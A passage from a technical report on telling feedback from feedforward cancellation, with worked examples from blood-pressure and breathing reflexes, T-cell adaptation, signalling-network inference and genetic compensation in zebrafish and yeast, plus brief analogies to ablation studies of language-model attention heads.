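The reflex would therefore leave 15% of a small disturbance uncorrected in a man lying flat and 21% in one tilted slightly. Earlier animal experiments gave loop gains between 1.0 and 3.5. The rabbit's loop gain of 0.58 is lower still, but it comes from one anaesthetised animal with its aortic nerves cut.

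The diagram also shows what the 15-degree tilt would do without the reflex. If noradrenaline stayed at its level for lying flat, pressure would fall by 24 mmHg, which is the tilt's direct effect. With the reflex active, pressure falls by 6 mmHg, which is the total effect. The total effect is a quarter of the direct effect, which implies a loop gain of 3, although the loop gain before the tilt was 5.62.

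The discrepancy arises because the tilt both lowered the pressure and reduced the plant's gain, so that the same amount of noradrenaline raised the pressure less. The 6 mmHg that remained therefore reflects the weaker loop after the tilt. Multiplying the average slopes for the tilted position gives 8.92 × 0.36 = 3.2, close to the 3 implied by the ratio. (The 3.75 is higher because it averages the seven men's individual products.) If the tilt had not changed the plant's gain, pressure would have fallen by less than 4 mmHg. The same problem can occur in a language model if disabling one head changes how strongly later heads respond to their input. The ratio of total to direct effect then describes the damaged model rather than the intact one.

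The measurements have other weaknesses. The level of noradrenaline in the blood depends on both how much the nerves release and how quickly the body removes it. The plant's line is based on only two points for each posture, and both relationships are linear only over a limited range. Seven men are too few to establish a normal value.

### Why a strong breathing reflex can oscillate

High loop gain is mostly an advantage in controlling blood pressure, but the literature on breathing treats it mainly as a danger, because a strong correction that arrives late can keep a disturbance going. Chemical sensors in the brainstem respond to carbon dioxide, and those near the carotid sinuses respond to both carbon dioxide and oxygen. If breathing becomes too shallow, carbon dioxide accumulates and the sensors increase the drive to breathe. The review *Quantification of ventilatory control in sleep apnea*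 (2026), by Nassi, Oppersma and colleagues, describes this loop by its controller gain, plant gain and delay. Controller gain is the change in breathing for a given change in blood gases, and plant gain is the change in blood gases for a given change in breathing. The delay is mostly the time blood takes to travel from the lungs to the sensors.

When breathing swings above and below normal, carbon dioxide accumulates for as long as breathing is too shallow, so it peaks about a quarter of a cycle after breathing is weakest. If the delay adds another quarter, the drive to breathe is strongest when breathing is already strongest. Suppose breathing first falls 10 units below normal. With a loop gain of 0.5 at this rhythm, it rises 5 units above normal half a cycle later, then falls 2.5 below, and the oscillation dies away. With a loop gain of 1.2, it rises 12 units above normal, then falls 14.4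 below, and the swings grow until breathing stops at the low point of each cycle.

Even when the loop gain L is below 1, the delayed correction adds to any continuing disturbance at this rhythm, so the loop multiplies the disturbance by 1/(1 − L). The factor is 2 when L is 0.5 and 10 when L is 0.9. The same formula gave the earlier result that the rabbit's reflex enlarged a pressure wave by a quarter.

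The consequences can be serious during sleep, because a sleeping person has no conscious drive to keep breathing. *Inherent vs. Induced Loop Gain Abnormalities in Obstructive Sleep Apnea* (Deacon-Diaz and Malhotra, 2018) reports that in non-REM sleep, a fall in carbon dioxide of only 3 to 6 mmHg is enough to stop breathing, which is called central apnoea. In obstructive apnoea, the throat narrows or closes. The two are related because low carbon dioxide also weakens the drive to the muscles that hold the throat open, so a person who breathes too hard after one obstruction may bring on the next.

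Heart failure tends to raise loop gain by slowing the circulation and making the sensors more responsive. High altitude also makes them more sensitive. Brown, Boulet and colleagues (2020) had healthy young men sleep in air with 13.5% oxygen, against about 21% in ordinary air (*Angiotensin II-Type I Receptor Antagonism Does Not Influence the Chemoreceptor Reflex*). The men's breathing interruptions rose from about two an hour to more than seventy. Their loop gain averaged 0.88 and correlated at 0.93 with the number of interruptions. The experimenters calculated loop gain and counted interruptions from the same recordings, which may account for some of the correlation.

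### Estimating loop gain from an ordinary night's sleep

Laboratories can measure the breathing loop by changing the air that a sleeper inhales, or by briefly lowering the pressure in a mask that holds the throat open. The second method is called a CPAP drop, after continuous positive airway pressure, the treatment that uses such masks. Both methods take time and specialised equipment. Terrill, Edwards and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ventilatory control contribution to sleep apnoea using polysomnography*, proposed using the recordings that sleep clinics already make. In these recordings, the illness itself supplies the disturbance that an experimenter would otherwise have to add. When the throat closes, breathing falls even though the brain's drive to breathe has not fallen. The drive then builds up, and becomes visible as a burst of heavy breathing when the throat reopens.

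The method uses airflow at the nose and brain-wave recordings that show when the sleeper briefly wakes. A model with four unknowns predicts the drive to breathe from the preceding airflow. Three describe the chemical response: its steady gain L0, its time constant τ (how slowly it builds up), and its delay. The fourth is the extra drive whenever the sleeper wakes. Without it, the fit would attribute the whole burst of breathing on waking to the chemical reflex and overestimate the loop gain. A computer adjusts the four numbers in each seven-minute stretch to match the predicted drive to the measured breathing, using only breaths taken while the throat was open. This is a direct method in the terms of the previous section.

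For a disturbance that repeats f times a minute, with τ in minutes, the model's loop gain is

L(f) = L0 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

Terrill and colleagues report loop gain at one cycle a minute, which is close to the rhythm of sleep apnoea. They found time constants of about two minutes, which makes the square root about 12.6 and reduces a steady loop gain of 7.5 to 0.6 at that rhythm. The steady gain determines how much of a lasting disturbance remains, but whether breathing oscillates depends on the gain at the natural rhythm. The model also predicts that rhythm. With a delay of about ten seconds, the correction falls half a cycle late when the cycle lasts about 40 seconds, which is close to the average of 38 seconds that Terrill and colleagues obtained from their patients.

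In simulated recordings, the method recovered the true loop gain to within 0.09 in 95% of cases, though this was a favourable test because the simulation used the same equations as the fitted model. In 28 patients, the estimates correlated at 0.63 with those from CPAP drops on other nights, so one measure accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other. Estimated loop gain fell by 0.23 when patients breathed extra oxygen and by 0.20 when they took acetazolamide, a drug that stabilises breathing. Other techniques had already established both effects.

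The review by Nassi and colleagues cites Terrill and colleagues for a much higher agreement with CPAP drops, an intraclass correlation above 0.8. That is hard to reconcile with 0.63, because an intraclass correlation also penalises differences in scale and does not normally exceed the ordinary correlation. Figures above 0.8 do occur in the literature for repeatability, which a method can have without agreeing well with another method. *Sleep apnea endotypes*, another review, gives such figures as typical for loop gain, although *Night-to-Night Variability of Polysomnography-Derived Physiologic Endotypic Traits* found 0.72 in 67 patients recorded on two consecutive nights.

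Different methods also give numbers on different scales. Deacon-Diaz and Malhotra compare one study of apnoea patients that found loop gains between 0.33 and 0.42 with another that found 0.7 to 10.6. The second study used CPAP drops, but Terrill and colleagues used the same technique and found an average of 0.57 at one cycle a minute. Whether a study measures steady gain or gain at a given rhythm could explain much of such a gap. Nassi, Amidi and colleagues (2026), in *Unravelling Sleep Apnea Dynamics*, automatically fitted another model to recordings from breathing belts worn by 465 patients. Median loop gains were 0.11 to 0.14 for groups with obstructive apnoea and 0.41 for patients with heart failure. The ordering is plausible, but clinical recordings include no true loop gain to check it against, so the group tested the method's accuracy on synthetic breathing.

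These differences matter for treatment. Terrill and colleagues found that a loop gain above 0.7 identified 80% of the patients who improved substantially on oxygen or acetazolamide, but wrongly included a third of those who did not. They chose the threshold to fit these patients, so it would probably perform worse in new ones. When loop gain is measured with breathing belts, even the typical patient with heart failure falls below 0.7. The 2026 review therefore warns against using one method's threshold with another, and calls for studies at several centres that compare the methods directly.

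Neither passive method can fully separate controller gain from plant gain without a measurement of carbon dioxide, because a sensitive reflex can produce the same breathing pattern as lungs that change the blood gases quickly. Both gains also rise during an apnoea, because as oxygen falls, the sensors become more responsive and each breath has a larger effect on the blood. They are highest when the throat reopens. Loop gain is a concept from linear systems, but *Central sleep apnea*, a review of that condition, acknowledges substantial nonlinearity in nearly every part of the breathing loop.

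Researchers also disagree about whether high loop gain causes obstructive apnoea or results from it. Deacon-Diaz and Malhotra found six studies that compared adult patients with people who did not have the condition. Three found no difference in loop gain. The other three found higher loop gain in the patients, but one traced it to the plant, one to the controller, and one to neither. Repeated spells of low oxygen make the sensors more responsive, and the effect fades when oxygen returns to normal. Many of the patients had used a mask for months or years before the tests, which could have removed a difference that the illness had caused. One study followed newly diagnosed patients, and their loop gain stayed high after six weeks of treatment. But its test measured only the response to carbon dioxide, so it would have missed a recovery in the response to low oxygen.

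## Adapting immune cells: telling feedback from feedforward cancellation

Physiologists who measure the baroreflex or the breathing loop already know that a loop exists, but biologists who study the chemistry inside a cell often don't. T cells are immune cells that recognise fragments of viruses and tumours, called antigens. Trendel and colleagues (2021) exposed human T cells to constant doses of a tumour antigen fixed to a plate. The cells released a burst of the signalling protein TNF-α, then their output declined although the antigen was still there.

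This is adaptation, and it is perfect if the final level does not depend on the dose. Either feedback or feedforward cancellation could produce it, and we cannot tell which from the final level alone. In *Cumulative dose responses for adapting biological systems*, Ankit Gupta and Eduardo Sontag looked for a difference between the two in how the cells' total output varies with the dose.

### Two models that adapt perfectly

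Let u be the antigen dose, y the cells' current output and x an internal substance that holds the output down. One of the paper's examples of a feedforward model is

dx/dt = u − x

dy/dt = u − 10·x·y

The dose u drives the output y directly, and it also produces x, which removes the output. Once x and y settle, their rates of change are zero. The first equation then gives x = u, and the second gives y = u/(10x) = 1/10 for every dose. If the dose doubles, y rises at first because x takes time to increase, then returns to 1/10 as x doubles too.

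The corresponding feedback model is

dx/dt = x·(y − 6)

dy/dt = u/x − y

Here x responds to the output, not the dose. Unless x is zero, it stops changing only when y = 6, and the second equation then gives x = u/6. The output therefore settles at 6 for every dose.

Dividing the first feedback equation by x shows that the logarithm of x changes at the rate y − 6, so the logarithm is a running total of the output's departures from 6. Engineers call this integral feedback, and it removes the error that a proportional thermostat leaves.

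### The cumulative dose response

Trendel and colleagues measured the TNF-α that had accumulated in the culture medium, not the rate at which the cells were releasing it. The cumulative dose response is this total at a fixed time T, viewed as a function of the dose:

cumulative response = ∫ y dt, from time 0 to time T

In the feedforward model, a higher dose gives a larger early burst but also builds up the inhibitor sooner, so the output at a given moment can be lower for a higher dose. But Gupta and Sontag proved that the total output up to any time T is never lower, for all positive values of the model's constants, provided that the output starts at its adapted level. They proved the same for the other standard feedforward model, in which x slows the production of y instead of speeding its removal. In that model, the output at every moment also rises with the dose.

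Integral feedback can behave differently. Adding up the feedback model's first equation over time gives

cumulative response = 6T + ln( x(T) / x(0) )

After a very long time x reaches u/6, so the total rises with the logarithm of the dose. Before that, x can overshoot and swing back, like a weight on a damped spring. A very large dose causes a burst that drives x far above its final value, and the output stays low until x comes down. Cells on a somewhat smaller dose recover sooner and may have a second burst before the experiment ends, in which case their total is higher than that of cells on the larger dose.

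This takes a large jump in dose. Gupta and Sontag studied a rescaled version of the model in which a dose of 1 leaves the cell unchanged. They proved that the total rises for increases up to a dose of about 5.8, and in their numerical calculations it did not begin to fall anywhere until the dose reached about 220.

The T-cell totals, measured hourly for eight hours and averaged over three replicates, did not rise steadily with the dose and oscillated somewhat. This pattern is inconsistent with both standard feedforward models but consistent with integral feedback.

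The evidence that the cells adapted at all is weaker. Gupta and Sontag had to estimate the release rate from the differences between hourly totals, and they call the results "very rough". Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a release rate, and they attribute this to numerical error or to TNF-α that did not come from the stimulation. Still, the estimates approached zero at every dose. The shape of the cumulative curve does not depend on these estimates, although three replicates are few for judging whether a curve really dips.

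The proofs also exclude only two small models, not feedforward cancellation in general. Trendel and colleagues had already suggested that a feedforward circuit with an added threshold could explain their data. The test doesn't work for linear systems either, because their total changes linearly with dose whether or not they contain a loop.

### Pulses, ramps and noise

Other tests vary the input over time. If the feedforward model receives a long series of identical pulses, the inhibitor x settles into a cycle that repeats with each pulse, because x depends only on the dose. The output does the same, because x steadily removes earlier differences in y. The model therefore cannot keep responding to only every second pulse. A feedback circuit can, because a strong response to one pulse may leave it suppressed when the next arrives.

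Rahi, Larsch and colleagues (2017), in *Oscillatory stimuli differentiate adapting circuit topologies*, used computer tests and mathematical proofs to propose two signs of negative feedback. One is this skipping of pulses, and the other is a recovery time that stays nearly the same when the pulse length changes. They used these signs to identify the circuit that dominates the timing of cell division in yeast. They also found a calcium feedback loop in a neuron that the worm *C. elegans* uses to follow chemical trails.

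A circuit that never skips may still contain feedback, because feedback allows skipping but does not guarantee it. Skipping does not prove negative feedback either. Sontag (2025), in *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, cautions that it may also occur in monotone systems, in which a larger input never lowers the output. These systems can have positive feedback but not negative feedback.

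A steadily rising input, or ramp, can distinguish circuits that respond alike when the input jumps to a new level and stays there. In *Adaptive information processing of network modules to dynamic and spatial stimuli*, Krishnan and Floros (2019) simulated many adapting circuits from the literature. On a ramp, some returned exactly to their old output, some settled at a new level and some kept climbing. Two circuits with very similar diagrams gave opposite results. But the type of response did not consistently match whether a circuit used feedback or feedforward. Both of the T-cell models above return to their old level on a ramp, so this test would not distinguish them.

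It may even be possible to do without a stimulus. The number of protein molecules in a single cell fluctuates at random, and a power spectrum shows how strong the fluctuations are at each frequency. Gupta and Khammash (2022), in *Frequency spectra and the color of cellular noise*, calculated the spectra of simple adapting circuits with a constant input. For feedforward circuits, the power always falls as the frequency rises. For negative feedback, the spectrum has a peak once the input is strong enough, because the correction arrives late and the output swings back and forth, as in the breathing loop. The formulas for their two example circuits give these values, in the model's own units:

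| Frequency | Feedforward circuit | Feedback circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 448 | 89 |
| 0.8 | 118 | 111 |
| 2 | 23 | 31 |

The formulas come from linearised models, and Gupta and Khammash checked them only against simulated cells. In a real cell, a peak could have other causes. In another simulation, they show that cell division can make protein levels oscillate without any feedback in the circuit. A fluctuating input could also produce a peak in a feedforward circuit's spectrum, because an adapting circuit removes slow changes in its input but lets faster ones through.

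### Disturbing the output itself

A more general test is to disturb the output after the point where the system senses the original cause. Feedback corrects such a disturbance, but feedforward cancellation does not, as with the open window in the heating example.

To try this on the feedforward model, set the dose to 1 and add a constant extra supply of 0.5 to the equation for y:

dy/dt = u + 0.5 − 10·x·y

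The inhibitor stays at x = 1, so the output settles at 1.5/10 = 0.15 instead of 0.10 and remains there. In the feedback model, set the dose to 6 and add an extra supply of 2:

dy/dt = u/x + 2 − y

The output y rises at first, and x grows in response until y is back at 6. This requires u/x = 4, so x = 1.5. The cell now makes 4 units itself, and the experimenter supplies the other 2.

Changing a constant in the output's own equation has a similar effect. If the 10 in the feedforward model becomes 20, the output halves permanently, but if y in the feedback model disappears twice as fast, x halves and the output returns to 6. The same test would apply to the fixed opposition that Ahmad and colleagues propose in language models.

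Feedback cannot correct every disturbance. With an extra supply of 8, the feedback model could not bring its output down to 6 even by stopping its own production. The disturbance must also affect the quantity that the loop senses. If T cells regulate a signal inside the cell and do not sense the TNF-α around them, they would not correct for TNF-α added to the medium, and a biologist could wrongly conclude that they have no feedback. A return to the old level is therefore better evidence for feedback than a failure to return is for feedforward cancellation.

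The test also helps with a mathematical difficulty. A change of coordinates can rewrite a feedforward system that adapts as integral feedback. Gupta and Sontag mention this in general terms, and a linear feedforward model from their paper shows how it works:

dx/dt = u − x

dy/dt = x − u − y

The input lowers y directly and raises it through x, so y always settles at zero. Now define a new variable, w = x + y. Adding the two equations gives

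dw/dt = −y

and replacing x by w − y in the second equation gives

dy/dt = w − 2y − u

In these equations, w is a running total of the output's departures from zero, with the sign reversed, and it acts on the output to correct them. The equations therefore describe integral feedback, even though only y's own decay depends on y in the original system.

Adding a disturbance reveals the difference. If the experimenter adds d to the original equation for y, the output settles at d, uncorrected. In the new coordinates, d also appears in the equation for w, because w includes y by definition, so the supposed controller no longer measures the output accurately. A physical integrator that sensed y would not have this extra term and would bring y back to zero. To call a system feedback in a useful sense, a biologist therefore needs to identify x or w with something in the cell that the experimenter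 can disturb separately.

Even with a physical diagram, whether to call a system feedforward or feedback can be a matter of choice. Sontag describes an ordinary epidemic as an incoherent feedforward system, because a higher transmission rate causes more infections but also depletes the supply of people who can still catch the disease. The epidemic also contains a feedback loop, since the number of infected people affects how fast susceptible people become infected, which in turn affects the number infected. Sontag applies the term based on the signs of the paths from input to output, whether or not the system also has loops.

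### Why a real cause can show no correlation

Perfect adaptation makes ordinary statistics misleading. Across dishes of perfectly adapted T cells, the antigen dose would show no relation to the rate of TNF-α release, even though the antigen caused the release.

*Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) uses a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain to explain the problem. The water level rises when inflow exceeds outflow and falls when inflow is lower. Pressure at the drain is proportional to the water level, and outflow is proportional to pressure times the drain's size.

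Suppose water flows into and out of a bathtub at 10 litres a minute, and someone doubles the size of the drain. Outflow jumps to 20 litres a minute, then declines as the water level and pressure fall, until it is back at 10. At equilibrium, outflow equals inflow whatever the size of the drain. In a survey of many settled bathtubs whose taps were set without regard to their drains, drain size would be related to water level but not to outflow. The survey would miss the temporary increase in outflow that a larger drain causes.

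Causal discovery algorithms, which infer causes from statistical dependence, can go wrong in the same way. If two variables are independent, the algorithms usually conclude that neither causes the other. They can also get the direction of a cause wrong. While the bathtub is settling, the level determines the pressure and the pressure drives the outflow. At equilibrium, though, inflow fixes the outflow, outflow and drain size together fix the pressure, and the pressure fixes the level. Blom and Mooij note that when Dash ran a standard algorithm on simulated data from settled bathtubs, it produced arrows in the equilibrium order, from outflow to pressure and from pressure to level.

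The simplest remedy is to change the input and record the response over time, before the system settles. If only settled data are available, Blom and Mooij offer another test, but the experimenter must know which equation an intervention changes. When the experimenter changes the mechanism that directly governs a variable, the other variables may shift while that variable keeps its old equilibrium value. If so, the system is capable of perfect adaptation. For example, partly blocking the bath's drain acts directly on outflow, but once the bath has settled, the water is deeper and the outflow is the same as before.

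## Signalling networks and gene knockouts: direct links and compensation

Blom and Mooij's test works only if the experimenter knows which mechanism an intervention acts on. Cell biologists often know this, because they can suppress one chosen protein at a time. They usually don't know which proteins affect each other directly, because a change in one soon spreads to the rest. In 2002, Boris Kholodenko and colleagues introduced modular response analysis, which infers the direct links from these widespread changes.

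### From global responses to direct links

The method treats a cell's machinery as a set of modules. A module can be a single protein or a group of molecules that do a job together, provided that one measurement captures its activity. Kholodenko (2007), in *Untangling the signalling wires*, distinguishes two kinds of response. The local response, r, is the fractional change in one module when another changes by a small fraction and all the remaining modules stay fixed. The global response, R, is the change in a module after the experimenter disturbs some part of the network and everything settles. They correspond to the direct effect and the total effect, but for every pair of modules instead of a single output. A biologist can measure only the global responses, because nobody can hold every other protein in a living cell still. (In a language model, an experimenter can do exactly that.)

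Suppose that module 1 activates module 2 with a strength of 0.8, and module 2 inhibits module 1 with a strength of 0.5. The experimenter gives module 1 a push that would raise it by 1 if module 2 did not respond. Once the network has settled, the changes x1 and x2 satisfy

x1 = 1 − 0.5·x2

x2 = 0.8·x1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x1 = 1/1.4, or about 0.71, and so x2 is about 0.57. This is the thermostat formula with a loop gain of 0.4, the product of the two strengths. A push of the same size on module 2 works out in the same way, and the four global responses are:

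| | Push on module 1 | Push on module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in module 1 | 0.71 | −0.36 |
| Change in module 2 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

To recover the links, the experimenter uses the fact that the push on module 1 does not touch module 2 directly. Module 2 can have changed only because module 1 did, so the link from 1 to 2 is 0.57/0.71 = 0.8. In the same way, the link from 2 to 1 is −0.36/0.71 = −0.5. With more than two modules, a change can arrive by several routes at once, and a single division no longer separates them. Each push then supplies one equation for every module that it does not act on directly, and solving all the equations together gives

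r = −[diag(R⁻¹)]⁻¹ R⁻¹

Here R is the matrix of global responses, R⁻¹ is its inverse, and diag(R⁻¹) keeps only the inverse's diagonal entries. By convention, each module's local response to itself is −1. In the example, the rows of R⁻¹ are (1, 0.5) and (−0.8, 1). Both diagonal entries are 1, so the formula only reverses the signs. The rows of r are (−1, −0.5) and (0.8, −1), and the off-diagonal entries are the two original links.

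The experimenter does not need to know how strong the pushes were. If the push on module 1 were twice as strong, the first column of R would double and the first row of R⁻¹ would halve. Dividing that row by its diagonal entry, which also halves, cancels the change. Kholodenko and Sontag call this rather surprising in *Determination of Functional Network Structure from Local Parameter Dependence Data*. It is useful because a biologist may know which protein a treatment acts on without knowing how strongly.

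The matrix r shows whether there is a loop. If module 2 did not act back on module 1, a push on module 2 would not change module 1, and the corresponding entry of r would be zero.

The formula fails for the perfectly adapting feedback model of the previous section, whose inhibitor x settles only when the output y is 6. Holding y at 7 would make x grow without limit, so x's local response to y has no finite value, and the formula divides by zero. Kholodenko and Sontag assume that each module would settle if the others were held fixed. Without that assumption, their method still finds the relative sizes of the influences on each module, which is enough to show that y influences x.

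### When modules are not separate

The method needs a network that has settled and one disturbance for each module. Each disturbance must be small enough that responses stay roughly proportional to it, and it must directly affect only its own module. Biologists call this last condition insulation, and it is easy to violate without noticing.

*Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity* (Lill, Rukhlenko and colleagues, 2019) analyses an experiment on MEK and ERK, two enzymes in a chain that carries signals from the cell's surface. Prabakaran and colleagues had mixed purified enzymes in a test tube, so that MEK activated ERK but ERK could not regulate MEK, and then applied modular response analysis. When they disturbed the ERK module by changing the total amount of ERK, the analysis indicated that ERK activated MEK, but when they instead changed the amount of the enzyme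 that switches ERK off, it indicated that ERK inhibited MEK.

The inhibition has a physical basis, because inactive ERK binds to active MEK and ties it up. The activation is an error that arose because some of the MEK was bound to ERK. Changing the amount of ERK therefore disturbed both modules directly, and the direct disturbance of MEK appeared in the results as a link that did not exist. Lill and colleagues show that disturbances that each affect only one module all give the same, correct network. If experimenters can change only the total amounts of protein, also measuring the bound pairs can sometimes correct the analysis.

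### Growth factors and hormone receptors

One early application was a search for feedback in the same chain of enzymes. PC12 cells, a laboratory line, divide when given the growth factor EGF and mature into nerve-like cells when given another, NGF. Both factors activate ERK through the enzymes RAF and MEK, but the activation is brief with EGF and lasting with NGF. Kholodenko describes how Santos, Verveer and Bastiaens suppressed each of the three enzymes in turn and calculated the links between them. ERK inhibited RAF under EGF but strongly activated it under NGF.

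They also changed the cells' behaviour by changing the feedback. Adding a chemical that activates another enzyme, protein kinase C, turned the negative feedback under EGF into positive feedback, and the cells matured as if they had received NGF. Blocking protein kinase C made cells given NGF divide. Kholodenko cautions that a link in such a map may not be a physical contact, since it may run through unmeasured proteins.

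*An R package for generic modular response analysis* (Jimenez-Dominguez, Ravel and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect of an unmeasured module most clearly, in a study of breast cancer cells. These cells have receptors for oestrogen and for retinoic acid, and each kind of receptor switches on its own set of genes. Earlier work had suggested that the two kinds of receptor suppress each other. The group suspected that two proteins that restrain both kinds, NRIP1 and LCoR, were involved. They disturbed the receptors by withholding the hormones, and the two proteins by destroying their messenger RNA, the copy of a gene from which the cell makes protein.

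When the analysis under oestrogen included only NRIP1 and LCoR, NRIP1 appeared to raise LCoR. Adding the oestrogen receptor as a third module made the same link weakly negative. NRIP1 inhibits the receptor and the receptor inhibits LCoR, so NRIP1 raises LCoR indirectly. With invented numbers, a direct link of −0.1 and two inhibitory steps of −0.8 and −0.5 would give a total effect of −0.1 + (−0.8 × −0.5) = 0.3. The two-module analysis measured this total effect, including the path through the receptor, much as the equivalent plant of the first motor included the response of the second.

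With all four modules included, the retinoic acid receptors inhibited the oestrogen receptor directly. Both kinds of receptor also raised NRIP1, which inhibited them both, so the crosstalk had a direct and an indirect route. The data did not establish that the oestrogen receptor directly inhibited the retinoic acid receptors. The link from LCoR to NRIP1 had a different sign when both hormones were present than when only one was. The links therefore describe the network in one state and may differ in another.

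To test their networks, the group predicted what would happen if they suppressed NRIP1 and LCoR together, which they had not done when calculating the links. They compared ten predictions with measurements over three tests. Three of the measurements fell just outside the 95% intervals, when we would expect at most one to do so. The intervals were probably somewhat too narrow, but the predictions were close enough to suggest that the networks were broadly right.

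### What noise does to the links

Measurements in cells are noisy, and calculating r can greatly magnify the noise because, as in closed-loop identification, the divisor can be close to zero. Suppose each measurement in the first example can be wrong by up to 0.03. With the full push, the estimated link from module 1 to module 2 could be anywhere between 0.73 and 0.88. With a push one-tenth as strong, the changes are only 0.071 and 0.057, and the estimate could be anywhere between 0.27 and 2.1.

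*Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods* (Thomaseth, Fey and colleagues, 2018) simulated two signalling networks with realistic noise. Errors in the links included many extreme values, unlike errors in the global responses, and a single set of measurements sometimes gave the wrong network. Removing 80% of a protein gave more reliable links than removing 50% or 25%, even in a strongly nonlinear network, where a large disturbance biases the estimates. Averaging over three or six repetitions reduced the scatter but not the bias.

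The need for small steps therefore conflicts with the need for a clear signal. In *Modular response analysis reformulated as a multilinear regression problem*, Borg, Colinge and Ravel (2023) raised or lowered each reaction rate in a simulated six-module network by 50%, without adding noise. The method reported links that did not exist, because the responses were not proportional to the disturbances. With noise, steps of 1% produced very large errors. A language model gives practically the same numbers each time it processes the same text, so an experimenter who applies the matrix method to its layers, which form a network without loops, can use much smaller steps.

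The standard calculation already works poorly with ten modules. Borg and colleagues treat every repetition as a separate equation and look for the links that best fit all of them. Their results were competitive on simulated networks of up to 1,000 modules. *Application of modular response analysis to medium- to large-size biological systems* (Mekedem, Ravel and Colinge, 2022) used real data from nine human cell lines in which other researchers had suppressed between 815 and 938 genes one at a time. Its version found more known interactions than most rival methods. However, the database of known interactions used as the standard is incomplete, so nobody can say how many of the new links are real.

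### The zebrafish that did better without a gene

Modular response analysis assumes that the links stay the same while the network settles. But given more time, a cell may also make more of some proteins or start making ones it didn't make before. Geneticists ran into this problem when they compared gene knockouts with knockdowns. A knockout permanently changes the DNA, while a knockdown reduces the messenger RNA or the protein, usually for a limited time, without changing the DNA.

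In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015), Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues compared knockdowns with knockouts in zebrafish. They studied egfl7, a gene for a protein that surrounds the cells of blood vessels. For the knockdown, they injected embryos with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that stops the cell from translating a chosen messenger RNA. It removed about 80% of the protein, and such injections cause severe defects in the blood vessels. For the knockout, they deleted four letters of the gene, which left at most a short, faulty fragment of the protein. Fewer than 5% of these mutants had bleeding in the brain. The rest looked normal, and mutants grew into fertile adults. The knockdown apparently did much more harm than the knockout, even though it removed less of the protein.

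To test whether the morpholino was toxic, Rossi and colleagues bred fish that each carried one mutant copy of the gene and injected all the offspring. About a quarter of the offspring inherit two mutant copies and have no normal protein for the morpholino to remove. Toxicity should have harmed these embryos as much as their siblings. Among 32 embryos with damaged vessels, 17 had two normal copies, 12 had one, and only 3 had none. Inheritance alone would have given about 8, 16 and 8. At half the dose, only 1 of 42 damaged embryos had two mutant copies, compared with 8 of 10 healthy-looking ones.

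The morpholino therefore did its damage mainly by removing the protein, and something was protecting the mutants. Of the more than 6,000 proteins the group measured, only Emilin3a differed significantly between mutants and normal embryos. It shares an important section with the missing protein, and the mutants had over five times as much of it. Knockdown embryos showed no significant increase. When the group injected messenger RNA for Emilins together with the morpholino, a significant proportion of the embryos did not develop the circulatory defects. Rossi and colleagues expect that other genes contribute too.

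In *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage*, Sztal, McKaige and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in a zebrafish muscle gene. Their mutants had only mild defects, the morpholino had no effect on them, and a related actin gene was more active than usual.

### What triggers the compensation

Embryos with the knockdown had weak blood vessels but did not correct them. This is evidence against feedback, in which the embryo would detect weak vessels and correct them, although the mutants' response looks like feedback. Rossi and colleagues found further evidence against it in a second gene, vegfaa. Mutants raised the activity of a related gene, vegfab, but embryos did not when the group blocked the Vegfaa protein and left its gene intact. The trigger therefore had to lie somewhere between the DNA and the working protein.

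In *Genetic compensation*, El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017) considered two main possible triggers for the response, DNA damage and the faulty messenger RNA copied from the damaged DNA. If DNA damage were the trigger, even a harmless mutation should set off the response. But Rossi and colleagues had already seen that deleting three DNA letters, which removed one unimportant building block from the protein, did not raise Emilin levels.

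Later experiments pointed to the messenger RNA. Many mutations introduce a premature stop signal, and cells destroy RNA that contains one through a process called nonsense-mediated decay. Max Planck PhDnet's *Nature favours Nonsense* (2019) describes an egfl7 mutant that produces no faulty RNA. This mutant lacked the protein as permanently as the first one, but it did not compensate, and its blood vessels had strong defects. The review *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* reports that one protein in the decay process, Upf3b, interacts with a complex that changes how DNA is packaged and so activates the compensating genes. It also notes that compensation can be absent in young mutants and present in older fish, which this mechanism does not explain.

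In this report's terms, the zebrafish response is closer to feedforward cancellation than to feedback. The mutation affects the blood vessels by two routes. It removes Egfl7, and this loss harms the vessels. It also produces faulty RNA, whose destruction leads to more Emilin, which protects them. No step in this account responds to the state of the vessels. The response also depends on how the experimenter removed the protein. An ablation study could have the same problem if later layers responded to the unusual vector that replaced a head's output rather than to the loss of the head's function.

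Other cases do look like feedback. El-Brolosy and Stainier suggest using knockdowns to recognise them, because a cell that senses the loss of a protein's function should respond to a knockdown as well as to a knockout. HDAC-1 and HDAC-2, two related enzymes in human and mouse cells, pass this test, since knocking out or knocking down either one raises the level of the other. Another test is to restore the missing protein. When researchers did this with β-actin in mouse cells that lacked its gene, the level of the related γ-actin stayed high, so the cells were evidently not responding to the amount of β-actin.

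### Duplicate genes in yeast

A related gene often does not compensate for a lost one. Yeast has hundreds of pairs of duplicate genes, many of which still do similar jobs, and a cell can often lose either member of a pair without much harm. In *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels in Response to Deletion*, DeLuna, Springer and colleagues (2010) attached a fluorescent label to one member's protein, deleted the other member, and measured the change in the cells' brightness. They grew cells with and without the deletion in the same well to keep conditions identical.

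Of 202 accurately measured proteins, 29, or about 15%, changed significantly in abundance when their duplicate was missing. Of these, 23 rose, typically by a factor of 1.7, and 6 fell. Deleting unrelated genes had no such effect. The share may be lower among duplicates as a whole, because strongly expressed genes were more likely to respond and the measurements left out the most weakly expressed ones. When a yeast cell survives the loss of one duplicate, the usual reason may therefore be that the other was already making enough protein. An experiment that measures only changes in protein levels would miss this kind of backup.

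The proteins that rose did so only when the cell needed them. Lys20 and its partner make the amino acid lysine. After the loss of its partner, Lys20 rose when the medium lacked lysine but not when lysine was supplied. Hxk1, which cells need for using glucose, rose in glucose but not in ethanol. We would expect this pattern if the cell sensed a shortage of the end product, and it fits feedback much better than the zebrafish response does. An experimenter who tests for compensation under only one set of conditions may therefore miss it.

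### Fast and slow interventions

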